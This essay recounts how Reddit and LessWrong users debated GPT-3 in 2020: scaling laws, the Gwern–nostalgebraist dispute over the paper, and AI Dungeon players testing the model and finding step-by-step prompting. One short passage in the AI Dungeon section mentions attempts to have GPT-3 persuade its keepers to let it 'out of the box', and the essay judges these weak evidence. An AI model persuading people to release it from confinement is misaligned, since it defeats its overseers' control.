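# Reddit's AI-risk discussion in 2020: GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

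## GPT-3 and the Reddit communities that discussed it

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that takes a piece of text and continues it. The American company OpenAI made it public in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how it was built and tested. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers in a neural network that are set during training. Its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2, has 1.5 billion parameters and otherwise nearly the same design.

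For the rest of 2020, users of several forums on Reddit, a website where people post and vote on links and comments, argued over what the jump in size meant. Some saw GPT-3 as an expensive way to gain a few points on standard tests. Others took it as evidence for the scaling hypothesis, the claim that simple neural networks will become generally intelligent if they are large enough and trained on enough varied data. The question mattered especially to people who worried about the dangers of advanced AI. If size was the main thing missing, money could buy it, and their timelines (estimates of when AI will match or exceed people at most intellectual work) might be decades too long.

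### Predicting the next word

Training a model like GPT-3 means repeating one exercise an enormous number of times. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody labels the text or tells the model what to learn from it.

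The loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives about 0.69, and one in ten gives about 2.3. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text that they kept out of training. The unit is the nat, or the bit if the logarithm is base 2.

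A model that predicts text well doesn't automatically do what someone wants. Before GPT-3, developers usually addressed this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task or style. This worked, but each new task typically needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, and a fine-tuned model could score well by picking up quirks of its dataset.

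Brown and colleagues tried to do without it. They put the task into the prompt, the text that the model receives and then continues. In few-shot learning, the prompt contains a few worked examples, and the model isn't trained any further. One of their prompts begins with a solved case, "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob". An unsolved one follows about George, who has bought baseball equipment: "a ball, a glove, and a ____. →". The prompt doesn't explain the exercise, so the model has to infer from the pattern that it should supply exactly one missing word, which a human reader would guess to be "bat".

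The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, so whatever it picks up from the examples lasts only as long as the prompt does. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from its training text.

### What OpenAI tested and found

The team trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens of text. They tested each model with no examples in the prompt, with one, and with as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100. The seven smaller models are almost as important here as the largest, because comparing all eight shows a trend with size that GPT-3 alone could not.

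GPT-3 did best on tests that resemble its training. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when a reader would need the whole paragraph to guess it. The best earlier system got 68.0% right. GPT-3 got 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with several, in the fill-in-the-blank format of the Alice prompt. A single example lowered its score to 72.5%, and the fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points. The ability to use examples apparently came with size. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 71.2% with several examples, ahead of a fine-tuned system that scored 68.0% and could search 21 million documents.

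GPT-3 trailed badly on other tests, including SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks that researchers used in 2020 as a general benchmark. It averaged 71.8, well below the best fine-tuned model's 89.0 and barely above the 69.0 of a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a far smaller and older model. On the task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and the team tried several phrasings of the question without getting a strong result.

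GPT-3 may have seen some of the test answers during training, because a bug in OpenAI's filter had left parts of some tests in the training text. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so Brown and colleagues rescored each test using only the questions that showed no overlap with that text. The LAMBADA score fell from 86.4% to 86.0%, and most others changed about as little, though the team flagged a few results as suspect.

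A specialist would have found GPT-3's results mixed, with records on some tests and a mediocre score on the best-known one. But *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a discussion among researchers, reports that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data.

### The scaling law

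OpenAI had reason to expect that a bigger model would predict better, and by roughly how much. Four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained a large number of models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss of each. The results fell on smooth curves. A scaling law is a measured formula of this kind, for how loss falls as model size, data or computing power grows. For model size N, with plenty of data, theirs was

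L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The curve is a power law, so each doubling of N multiplies the loss by the same factor, here 0.95. The network's proportions hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters.

The same work suggested that model size should rise as the 0.73 power of computing power and the amount of training text only as the 0.27 power, so most of any added computing power should go into a bigger model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the development of models as large as GPT-3 to this recommendation.

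Brown and colleagues then fitted a curve to their own eight models and some tiny extra ones. With C for the computing power used in training, it reads

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations. That is a little over 3.1 × 10²³, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Raising 3,640 to the power −0.048 gives about 0.675, and multiplying that by 2.57 gives a loss of about 1.73 nats. This means GPT-3 typically gave the correct next token a probability of between one in five and one in six.

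An exponent of 0.048 is small, so doubling the computing power lowers the loss by only about 3%, and ten times as much lowers it by about 10%. Halving the loss would take nearly two million times as much. If the curve held, a successor trained with a thousand times GPT-3's computing power would reach a loss of about 1.24.

Readers could find diminishing returns in that arithmetic, but the curve had also kept its shape. Brown and colleagues extended the trend to models trained with a hundred times more computing power and saw little, if any, departure from it. The formula that Kaplan and colleagues had published in January, based on models no larger than GPT-2, gives a loss of about 1.76 for GPT-3's computing power. The two formulas count computation a little differently and rest on different text, so the close match is partly luck. Still, a forecast based on small models was about right for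 one more than a hundred times larger. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually, since loss can't fall to zero on text that is partly unpredictable, but they saw no sign of that yet.

A widely read comparison in Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* overstates GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2. Gwern writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss is about 2.3 nats, so the drop was closer to a quarter. Even that estimate is rough, because the two losses were measured on different text.

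The harder problem is predicting from a model's loss how well it will do practical tasks. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a forecasting post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that scores on practical tests can't be read directly off the scaling laws, because the tests differ from the task the model trained on. In arithmetic, for example, the second-largest of the eight models, with 13 billion parameters, got fewer than one in ten three-digit additions right, while GPT-3 got 80.2%. By the formula, the loss fell by only about 12% between them. The rule for loss couldn't be used to predict where the next jump in ability would come, or whether there would be one.

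### The subreddits

Reddit contributed to GPT-3's training data before its users discussed the model. To find web pages worth training on, OpenAI had collected pages that Reddit users linked to, keeping only links with at least 3 karma, Reddit's vote score. An enlarged version of this collection made up 22% of GPT-3's training mix.

Reddit consists of thousands of separate forums, called subreddits, each with its own moderators and habits. The largest one covered here is r/MachineLearning, where researchers, engineers and students discuss new papers. A 2019 guide in Analytics India Magazine described it as a place exclusively for research-oriented enthusiasts. That description may be too narrow, since The Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning* estimates that some 686,000 people joined in 2020 alone. People there tended to judge GPT-3 as they would any other paper, by its method and its scores.

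r/slatestarcodex drew a different crowd. It grew up around *Slate Star Codex*, the blog of a Californian psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander. The blog had many readers in the technology industry, and Alexander, in *Statement on New York Times Article*, puts this down to its interest in scientific and technological progress, "especially artificial intelligence". He didn't run the forum day to day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *De-sneering my life*, calls him little more than a figurehead there.

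Both the blog and the forum had close ties to LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, founded in 2009 as a site for essays on reasoning and artificial intelligence. Many of Alexander's posts also appeared there, according to LessWrong's *Slate Star Codex* page, which links to the subreddit. Readers of r/slatestarcodex in 2020 were therefore likely to have seen the argument that AI might one day endanger humanity, and to ask how much closer GPT-3 brought that danger.

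The forum became more important that summer by accident. In late June, Alexander took his blog down because a *New York Times* reporter planned to print his real name. The wiki biography *Scott Alexander* says that he pointed readers to r/slatestarcodex and a sister forum. On 23 June, de Marco (2020), in *The Tragedy of the Cancels*, found him taking part in the discussion on the subreddit. The old posts came back in July with comments switched off, so readers could not comment on the blog during the weeks when outsiders were first trying GPT-3.

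r/AIDungeon belonged to the players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a language model writes what happens after each of the player's moves. They came for the stories, and the forum had no particular tie to LessWrong or to Alexander. It enters the argument because its members got their hands on a version of GPT-3 when few other people could.

Two pseudonymous writers supplied much of what the forums argued about. Gwern Branwen, who publishes long research essays on his website, gwern.net, made the best-known case for the scaling hypothesis. Gwern (2020) reported in *May 2020 News* that his newsletter had just outgrown a mailing service with a limit of 5,000 subscribers. The blogger nostalgebraist, who also posts on LessWrong, wrote the best-known critique of the GPT-3 paper, and the critique got its own thread on r/MachineLearning.

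### From the paper to r/mlscaling

The GPT-3 paper appeared on 28 May 2020 "to no fanfare", as Gwern recalled two years later in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. The model stayed on OpenAI's computers. On 11 June OpenAI (2020) announced an interface that let outside programmers send the model a prompt and get back a continuation, but they had to request access first. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) called this a free two-month private trial. It also gave content moderation as an example of a use, which Reddit, the company, was exploring as one of the first customers.

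Gwern had access to GPT-3 in June and spent a week using it to write poems and parodies. In July AI Dungeon released Dragon, its paid version built on GPT-3. On 30 October Gwern announced r/mlscaling, a subreddit for research on very large models, in a post that LessWrong's *Scaling laws* page still lists.

When the argument began on Reddit in the last days of May 2020, nobody outside OpenAI and its partners could prompt GPT-3. Commenters had to rely on the paper, with its tables and a few samples of text. Most people who wanted to try the model had a long wait. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications by 22 September (OpenAI, 2020) and did not drop the waiting list until 18 November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021).

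## The dispute over the paper and the scaling hypothesis, May and June 2020

GPT-3 got a cool reception at first. OpenAI released the paper without a blog post or a press campaign, and Gwern complained that researchers took little interest and that most of the public comment was snide. The blogger nostalgebraist, by contrast, expected the name "GPT-3" to raise inflated hopes, and he told readers he was being critical to "cut that hype off at the pass".

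### "A disappointing paper"

nostalgebraist (2020) wrote *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* in late May, as two posts on the blogging site Tumblr that he then combined for LessWrong, where Gwern and others answered him. He knew language models from long use. He had fine-tuned GPT-2 on at least 11 collections of text, and he ran a Tumblr bot built on it that had published more than 5,000 posts.

He first complained that GPT-3 was only a bigger GPT-2. By OpenAI's own account, other groups had already gone from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to 8, 11 and 17 billion, and GPT-3's 175 billion was a larger increase of the same kind. He argued that GPT-2 had been an advance because people didn't yet know how much a bigger model of this type could do, but that everyone knew by the time of GPT-3, which made it "the furthest thing from a fundamental advance".

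Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, was impressed by the same facts. He thought OpenAI had predicted in the GPT-2 paper that scaling up the same design would bring more general abilities, and had now confirmed it. Another commenter had half expected a hidden catch to stop the easy gains. GPT-3 raised that commenter's confidence that language models could be scaled up from 60% to 90%, and their estimate of the probability of some sort of transformative AI within five years from about 20% to 30%.

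nostalgebraist agreed that the result confirmed a prediction, but he had never doubted it. How much the paper should have moved anyone depended on how sure they had been beforehand, and here he later gave ground. In a review of his own post, he admitted that he had treated the similarity of large and small models as settled when it wasn't. He also withdrew his line that this was about the least interesting paper of its kind imaginable in 2020, though he stood by most of the rest.

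The few-shot results bothered him more. If a model really learns a task from its prompt, its score should keep climbing as the prompt gets longer. On the SuperGLUE benchmark, one example helped and further examples added little. He had at first overlooked another chart, in which larger models gained more from extra examples than smaller ones did. It impressed him more than the SuperGLUE chart, but he still thought it showed little about how well the model understood language.

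Arithmetic was nostalgebraist's strongest example. OpenAI had put 50 solved sums in the prompt before each question, and he asked what the model could learn from the fiftieth that it had not learned from the first 49. The model might have learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text, in which case it needed the examples only to identify the task, and a couple would be enough. Or it might be working out the rules of an unfamiliar system from the examples alone. That would be a general reasoning ability, which he thought would be remarkable in a language model, and he doubted the model had it.

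He proposed testing this by giving the model invented arithmetics in which the symbols have non-standard meanings. A general reasoner should do nearly as well on these as on real arithmetic, and should find complicated systems harder than simple ones, regardless of how closely they resemble real arithmetic. Nobody in the discussion reported running the test. One commenter, dxu, objected that many people would fail it too. Another, dmtea, was already convinced that the model could reason and called GPT-3 "the first ever proto-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence).

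The paper's arithmetic scores couldn't have settled the matter, because a low score could reflect the notation as much as the model's reasoning. Gwern pointed out that the way GPT-3 breaks text into tokens handicaps it on long numbers, and that writing the numbers with commas markedly improved its five-digit addition.

One experiment did impress nostalgebraist, and he couldn't see why OpenAI had given it so little attention. The team told the model that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited and started doing "crazy farduddles". Psychologists give children tests like this, and earlier language models had struggled with them. OpenAI tried six invented words, reported six successes and tested no further, though it had measured some 40 other tasks in detail.

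#### Fine-tuning and the flat curves

For practical use, nostalgebraist thought fine-tuning would always beat few-shot learning. In his own work, spending a few days preparing labelled examples gave better results than anything he could do without them. Few-shot learning would save those days, but he would have to spend time looking for a good prompt, accept a worse score and pay for far more computing power. The SuperGLUE results support his view for 2020, since GPT-3 needed nearly 600 times as many parameters as the fine-tuned BERT-Large to score just above it.

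Gwern's reply was short and rude. He called nostalgebraist "basically Reviewer #3", the stereotype of a harsh peer reviewer, and accused him of grumbling about missing charts and neglected pet tasks. dxu made the better argument, that nostalgebraist was confusing how useful a result is with how much can be learned from it. OpenAI had set out to see what happens at a size nobody had tried, and a clumsy tool can still be good evidence about that. nostalgebraist had taken few-shot learning for a demonstration, but OpenAI also meant it as a product, and he later wrote that the interface OpenAI released that summer had "blindsided" him.

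He and dxu then went through the paper's graphs task by task. nostalgebraist counted many tasks on which the curve had mostly flattened by 175 billion parameters, well short of what fine-tuned models could do. These tasks included questions about everyday physics, most of the reading-comprehension tests, and a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Several other curves were too noisy to read. dxu answered that a flat stretch might come before a jump. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, scores had barely moved between 2.6 and 13 billion parameters and then rose sharply at 175 billion. nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and saw only noise.

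With eight models per curve, neither of them could prove much about BoolQ. But dxu was clearly right about arithmetic, since a jump from under 10% to 80% on three-digit addition can't be noise. The word-meaning test was also weaker evidence than it looked, because its flat curve depended on OpenAI's prompt as well as its model. GPT-3 had scored at chance on the test, but a commenter later reported that a user named Matt Brockman had closed half of the gap by redesigning the prompt, without any fine-tuning.

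nostalgebraist criticised the paper, but he was not a sceptic about language models. He compared himself to a dog owner who criticises the methods of a clumsy study of whether dogs feel empathy and is then taken for someone who doubts that they do. He had already seen GPT-2 use words with subtlety and pick up the nuances of a prompt, so he learned little from seeing a model a hundred times larger do so in contrived tests. He doubted that making models larger would bring few-shot learning to human level on most tasks, and he thought that any general intelligence built on such models would need a better way of extracting the knowledge they contain.

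### Gwern's argument

Gwern made the opposite case in his May 2020 newsletter and later moved it to a separate page, *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The newsletter now only links to that page, which he has since revised. Some additions are dated from October 2020 to October 2025, and the explanation of how networks come to generalise cites a 2021 paper, so readers in June 2020 may have seen a somewhat different text.

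His argument starts with the loss, which had kept falling as OpenAI's scaling laws predicted. This surprised him because results from other large models had made him suspect that the curve was starting to bend, and that by 100 billion parameters further growth might be hard to justify. GPT-3 had nearly twice that many parameters, and its loss was still on the curve.

The next premise concerns what a model has to learn to reach a low loss. Gwern measures loss in bits per character, with rough figures from watching small models train. An untrained model needs 8 bits to predict a character. Learning how common each letter is lowers that to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. Somewhere between 1 and 2, they sound human, but only for a few sentences at a time.

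By then the remaining mistakes are obvious to a reader but barely affect the average loss. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that can't tell which pronoun is right, and gives "he" and "she" a probability of one half each, adds 1 bit to its loss. Spread over the 73 characters of the sentence, that is about 0.014 bits per character, in line with his figure of under 0.02. He estimates that describing a person as alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later adds even less, under a ten-thousandth of a bit.

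Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character. He argues that a good model falls short of a person in many cases where predicting the next word takes logic, a grasp of cause and effect or a sense of what other people are thinking. Each brings only a tiny gain, but he concludes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

That only shows what a perfect predictor would need. Gwern argues that real networks, which he describes as lazy, will acquire it too. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need to represent addition as a procedure, so it memorises the sums when trained on a small body of text. Text from the whole internet contains too many sums to store. Eventually the procedure takes less space than the sums, and a network large enough to hold it will learn it. He cites experiments with video games as evidence.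 Programs trained on a few hundred levels learned those levels and got worse at others, while programs trained on thousands began to solve levels they had never seen.

The last premise is that training a much larger model is affordable. Gwern estimated that GPT-3 had cost around $5 million to train, and the training used only about twice the computing power of one estimate for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program from the AI company DeepMind that played the board game Go. A model with trillions of parameters might cost $10 million to $100 million, which is a lot for a university department but very little for a government or a large company. He called this a hardware overhang, meaning that far more computing power was available and affordable than anyone was using to train a single model. If the other premises hold, somebody only has to decide to spend the money.

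#### The strong and the weak hypothesis

Gwern distinguishes two versions of the scaling hypothesis. The strong version holds that once researchers have a design that scales, such as GPT-3's, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. He attributes this view to OpenAI.

According to the weak version of the scaling hypothesis, size matters but isn't enough. Researchers still have to find the right algorithms, in effect rebuilding the brain module by module, and can scale up each module once they have invented it. Gwern attributes this view to DeepMind and uses it to explain why DeepMind hadn't built GPT-3 itself. He was interpreting DeepMind's view from outside, and his later forecasts about rival laboratories proved easier to check. nostalgebraist's position was closer to the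 weak version, since he expected general intelligence to need another component or a different kind of model.

GPT-3 was consistent with both views, since both allow a larger language model to get better at language. The evidence would distinguish them only if growth stalled until somebody had a new idea, and growth hadn't stalled by June 2020.

#### Gwern's own doubts

Gwern was scornful of the critics, but he wrote that the argument from prediction had never convinced him before GPT-3. It felt to him like a magic trick that began with a little information theory and ended with intelligence. Computer scientists know many methods that could solve any problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe, and prediction might have been another. Learning to reason might have required more text than exists, or a different design. A model might also have kept lowering its loss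 by learning more facts and phrases without ever learning to reason.

He answers these doubts by pointing out that GPT-3 had picked up abilities nobody designed into it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought the method would never produce such abilities. It does less to answer the worry about facts and phrases, because the loss doesn't show whether an improvement of a hundredth of a bit came from understanding pronouns or from memorising more song lyrics.

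### What a lower loss would bring

The weakest step in the argument is therefore the one from loss to ability. Two forecasting posts tried to measure how ability changes with loss, using OpenAI's own results, and they seem at first to disagree. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* grouped the tests into categories and found that most improved at a similar, fairly steady rate as the loss fell. The main exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words and ANLI, a deliberately tricky test of whether one statement follows from another. *Predictions for GPT-N* extended each test's curve and concluded that about half of the skills would probably gain little from a larger model.

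Much of the difference comes from averaging. *Predictions for GPT-N* shows the overall SuperGLUE score rising in a straight line, but lists three of its eight component tasks as unlikely to improve much. A curve can also be flat for different reasons. GPT-3 had little room to improve on LAMBADA, the last-word test, because it already scored 86%, whereas it had made almost no progress on the word-meaning test. A forecaster could be somewhat confident that the average would rise without knowing whether a particular skill would appear.

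Gwern considered a successor trained with 1,000 times GPT-3's computing power. Its loss would be about 1.24 by OpenAI's formula, so it would typically give the correct next token a probability of 29%, compared with GPT-3's 18%. He wrote "I don't know" about what it would be able to do, and he knew of nobody else who did.

He asked what a further cut of about 30% would bring if halving GPT-2's loss had brought so much. He got the halving by mixing bits and nats, and the real drop was closer to a quarter. A fairer comparison is with the GPT-2-sized model that OpenAI trained alongside GPT-3. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* gives that model's loss as 2.2, and the drop from 2.2 to 1.73 is 21%.

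The correction helps Gwern's case. The next thousandfold increase would bring a smaller gain than the last step by his own figures, but a larger one in consistent units, 28% compared with 21%. Anyone impressed by the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 had reason to expect another change in the loss at least as big, if someone paid for the increase and the curve held.

His comparison with people is less well supported. In a footnote, he guesses from a few scattered benchmarks that GPT-3's error is about twice a human's. He estimates that closing that gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing power, which would cost around $10 trillion in 2020 or, if costs kept halving every 16 months, about $1 billion in 2038. He himself calls the extrapolation irresponsible.

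It is also hard to reconcile with his figure of 0.7 bits per character for people. A token of English averages about four characters, so GPT-3's 1.73 nats per token is roughly 0.6 bits per character. Taken literally, these figures mean GPT-3 already predicted text as well as a person, though it plainly didn't reason like one. The comparison is crude because the texts differ. Still, a model trained on far more text than any human reads can make up for weak reasoning with many memorized facts and phrases, so it could predict text as well as people do without understanding it as well.

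The two writers did agree that the standard tests were a poor guide to what GPT-3 could do. Gwern found it odd that the usual scores would not lead a reader to expect its jokes and stories, and he wanted new tests for such flexible writing. A year later, nostalgebraist, writing as nost, argued in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) that people had learned little about GPT-3's abilities from few-shot scores, and that researchers should study it in more natural settings.

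### Scott Alexander puts it to his readers

On 10 June, Scott Alexander wrote about the dispute on *Slate Star Codex*. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast released a reading of the post two days later as *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020). Alexander wrote that he would be failing his brand if he ignored GPT-3, and warned that he was no expert. Like nostalgebraist, he began by saying that the model contained no revolutionary advance over GPT-2 and was "just much bigger".

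Alexander then wrote that two people he trusted, Gwern and nostalgebraist, "disagree pretty strongly on the implications of GPT-3". Gwern had got GPT-2 to write poetry, compose music and play a sort of chess, and nostalgebraist had trained it to imitate his own blog. Alexander said he didn't know enough to say who was right, and he hoped his readers' comments would be more productive than his post.

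## AI Dungeon lets the public test GPT-3, July 2020

Most of Alexander's readers couldn't check who was right because they had no access to GPT-3. In July 2020, the text adventure game AI Dungeon gave them some access to it.

Nick Walton built the first version of AI Dungeon at a hackathon in his last year of college. Players could type whatever they liked, whereas older text adventures accepted only the commands their programmers had planned for. The game first ran on GPT-2, and its stories soon became incoherent. Walton's company, Latitude, then got early access to GPT-3 and tested it with some players. In Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020), Walton recalls that these players could clearly tell when the switch happened and that many offered to pay for the better model.

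Latitude called the GPT-3 version Dragon and sold it to subscribers for $10 a month, with the first week free. In the launch post, Walton admitted that his sample story was "slightly cherry picked" but said its coherence was normal for Dragon. A Gizmodo reporter gave the old and new models the same opening, about a detective with a skull to investigate. In the old model's story, the detective drove up to a house while he was still standing at the crime scene. In Dragon's, he stayed at the scene and found a metal box with three playing cards inside.

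Players who didn't want a detective or fantasy story could choose a "custom" game and write the opening themselves. One commenter on *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a LessWrong post about experiments with Dragon, began by writing that the player was talking to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answered questions clearly and correctly. Dragon continued this text as it would any other story, producing an interview. Players could use an opening like this to ask about anything.

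### What players reported

In *GPT-3 space opera*, Kaj Sotala describes using the free week. He had found the older version amusing, but it quickly became incoherent. This time he wrote an opening about a prince in an imperial starfleet who wakes to alarms, and then stayed in character. Dragon introduced an unidentified ship and its commander, Captain Gruz. When Sotala had his own ship's computer look up the other ship, it returned a record listing 187 marines and a mission that matched what Gruz had already told him.

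Sotala called the results "scary". He had seen other people's games, but he found it quite different to type in his own random ideas and get a fitting reply much of the time. He told readers that he had deleted a few lines from the ends of replies, mostly where the game began to narrate his character's actions, and had sometimes told it to keep writing.

That makes his account more useful than most, though fiction is a lenient test because a reader can take an inconsistency as a twist. For example, Gruz begins by putting his marines at the prince's command and ends by telling the prince that he has orders to assist the marines.

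In an r/slatestarcodex thread called "A collection of amazing things GPT-3 has done", users claimed the model could do much more than write fiction. A reader emailed the economics blog Marginal Revolution about one long comment in the thread, and the blog published the email as *GPT-3, etc*. The reader wrote that, if the commenter was to be believed, Dragon had written computer code, tutored a student in pharmacology, composed poetry, and translated between English, French and Chinese. For the translations, the commenter had told the model to balance the author's intent with artistic liberty. One of the poems was a hymn to a moon goddess about quotas and missing packages in Amazon's warehouses.

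The reader also mentioned another user's conversation with the model about what it is like to be an AI, and ended the email with a much earlier forecast for general AI than before. The blogger who posted the email added that he had no opinion yet.

People who worry about AI had long discussed whether a confined AI could persuade its keepers to let it out. A LessWrong user soon asked whether anyone had tried to get GPT-3 to talk its way "out of the box". Another user replied that they had seen an attempt on r/slatestarcodex, but didn't say how it went. Even a persuasive attempt would have shown little about the danger of escape, because GPT-3 only continued the text it received, and a player who set up a scene with a captive AI was prompting it to write the captive's dialogue.

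### Testing a model through a game

Some people who tried to repeat these results couldn't. One commented on Zach Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, a LessWrong post about an experiment in AI Dungeon. They had a subscription, had turned Dragon on, and had tried both Robertson's prompts and some from the r/slatestarcodex thread, without getting "anything near as impressive". The model's replies also grew more confused as the game went on. After a request for a French or Romanian translation, it would translate later prompts without being asked.

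Robertson answered that the commenter had probably given up too early, since a player can respond to a bad answer and explain more. Another user suggested starting with about four examples of the task, asking a new question, and rerolling (having the game generate a different reply) until the answer is good, which "might take a lot of rolls". The user said the model does much better after about three rounds of this. The method is a form of few-shot learning, because each good answer stays in the text and becomes another example.

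It also means that a published transcript can leave out many failures. Suppose the model answers a question well one time in five. A player who tries up to ten times will get a good answer 89% of the time, and the transcript will show only that answer. On a yes-or-no question, a coin flip with one retry would be right three times out of four.

Rerolling matters much less for a long poem with a translation, because random text would almost never produce one. Gwern used to read 50 to 100 of GPT-2's poems to find one worth showing. With GPT-3 and a good prompt, he needed to read about five, and sometimes only three. Someone who saw only the best samples would therefore overrate GPT-3, but far less than they would have overrated GPT-2.

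On 2 August, Walton wrote on Twitter that he had noticed people using the game to test GPT-3, and that it was a poor test (nickwalton00, 2020). When a player wrote a custom prompt, GPT-2 generated the first piece of text that the game added, which most players hadn't known. Latitude had set it up this way to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's interface. GPT-3 generated everything after that, and Walton said that "basically the entire game runs on GPT-3".

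This may explain part of the failed reproduction. The commenter had started a custom game and pasted in Robertson's question about how to sum a list of numbers. If Latitude's rule was already in force, the disappointing reply came from GPT-2. Dragon would then have continued text that a much weaker model had begun, and a language model tends to match the quality of the text it is given. A note with the same warning about first replies was added to the post with the Hawking interviews on 19 August.

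Walton listed other differences. Latitude had fine-tuned the model on text adventures, blocked certain tokens, and trimmed unfinished sentences. Latitude also gave the model only the last 1,000 or so tokens of the game, roughly half of what GPT-3 could take in. The shorter input can't explain every lapse. In the Gizmodo reporter's game, Dragon described a woman on the first playing card, then a few lines later described the man on the second card as the same man shown on the first.

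Gwern later blamed most of Dragon's oddities on the fine-tuning. In May 2021 a user called Aurora looked through the text Latitude had used and found it badly written and full of violent and abusive material. A model fine-tuned on bad prose will write bad prose until the player's input steers it strongly away from that, which would explain why players had to warm Dragon up before it gave good answers.

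Many players weren't sure which model they were using. In *How far away is this from being implementable?*, the heavy user oceaninthemiddleofanisland recalls playing for a day on Griffin, the game's weaker model, after a subscription ran out, and not noticing because Griffin's Indonesian was still quite good. A blogger who had posted unimpressive results to Reddit took them back in *GPT-3* (2020), after finding that Dragon, the stronger model, had to be switched on in the settings. With Dragon on and the randomness turned down, the answers improved. Dragon answered that a bear Arjun shot in his pajamas was in the jungle, but that a spider he squished in his pajamas was in the pajamas. It still answered that an elephant is larger than the planet Venus, and it kept failing similar questions after the blogger gave it examples.

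#### Can a failure prove anything?

Gwern thought that critics concluded far too much from failures like the elephant. He argued that sampling "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A good answer shows that the model has the ability, provided it couldn't have reached the answer by luck or copied it from its training text. A bad answer may result from an unclear prompt, too few examples or settings that are too random. He compared this to an IQ test, which a child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly ace by accident.

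A case from that summer supports him. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of language models, looked for questions GPT-3 would get wrong by first trying them on AI Dungeon. They dropped the ones it answered sensibly and kept no record of them. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the remaining questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half, according to Gwern. Some of that improvement would have come from asking again, since the output is partly random. Still, half is a lot for questions selected because a version of the same model had failed them.

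A believer can use Gwern's rule to explain away any failure. For example, another commenter on the Hawking post told Dragon that all blargs are schminky but not all schminkies are blarg. The output described a blarg as a hairy man in pink underwear and a schminky as an ugly person with no sense of fashion, which the commenter took as total understanding of the logic. When several rerolls then produced nonsense, the commenter concluded that GPT-3 was perfectly capable of sophisticated logic but was imitating a dumb human.

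OpenAI's own interface offered a better way to test whether GPT-3 lacked an ability, because it could display the probability the model gave to each possible next token. Gwern used it on parity, the task of saying whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The two possible answers stayed at almost exactly 50% each no matter how many examples he added. If GPT-3 had some ability at the task and its errors came only from unlucky sampling, the right answer should have had a higher probability. AI Dungeon players couldn't see these probabilities, so their failures were weaker evidence than Gwern's that the model lacked an ability.

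### Step-by-step prompting

The players' most important discovery was a way to get better answers to arithmetic. Alex Reisner, in an *Atlantic* article of April 2026 titled "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'", credits AI Dungeon players on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of the article, dates the discovery to July 2020. The players asked a character in the game to solve a maths problem and explain it step by step, and the character got it right. One of the characters was Holo, a wolf-girl from a Japanese anime series. Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, gives the same month but credits both AI Dungeon players and early users of OpenAI's interface. Neither account credits Reddit.

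Robertson's experiment on LessWrong shows the method step by step. He used two games to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. The first took the front number off the list and returned the rest. The second added that number to a running total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the totals were 9, 12, 16 and 21. He rerolled twice when the reply wasn't an answer.

Dragon did worse on larger sums. Asked to add 38 to 455, it gave 483 instead of 493, along with a claim that it had remembered to carry this time. After more coaching, it gave 1,241 for 115 plus 23. Robertson had also designed the procedure and passed the numbers between the two games himself. A commenter warned that the most impressive demonstrations would tend to be those in which the human's share of the work was hardest to see. That warning fits this demonstration, although Robertson published everything readers needed to see his share.

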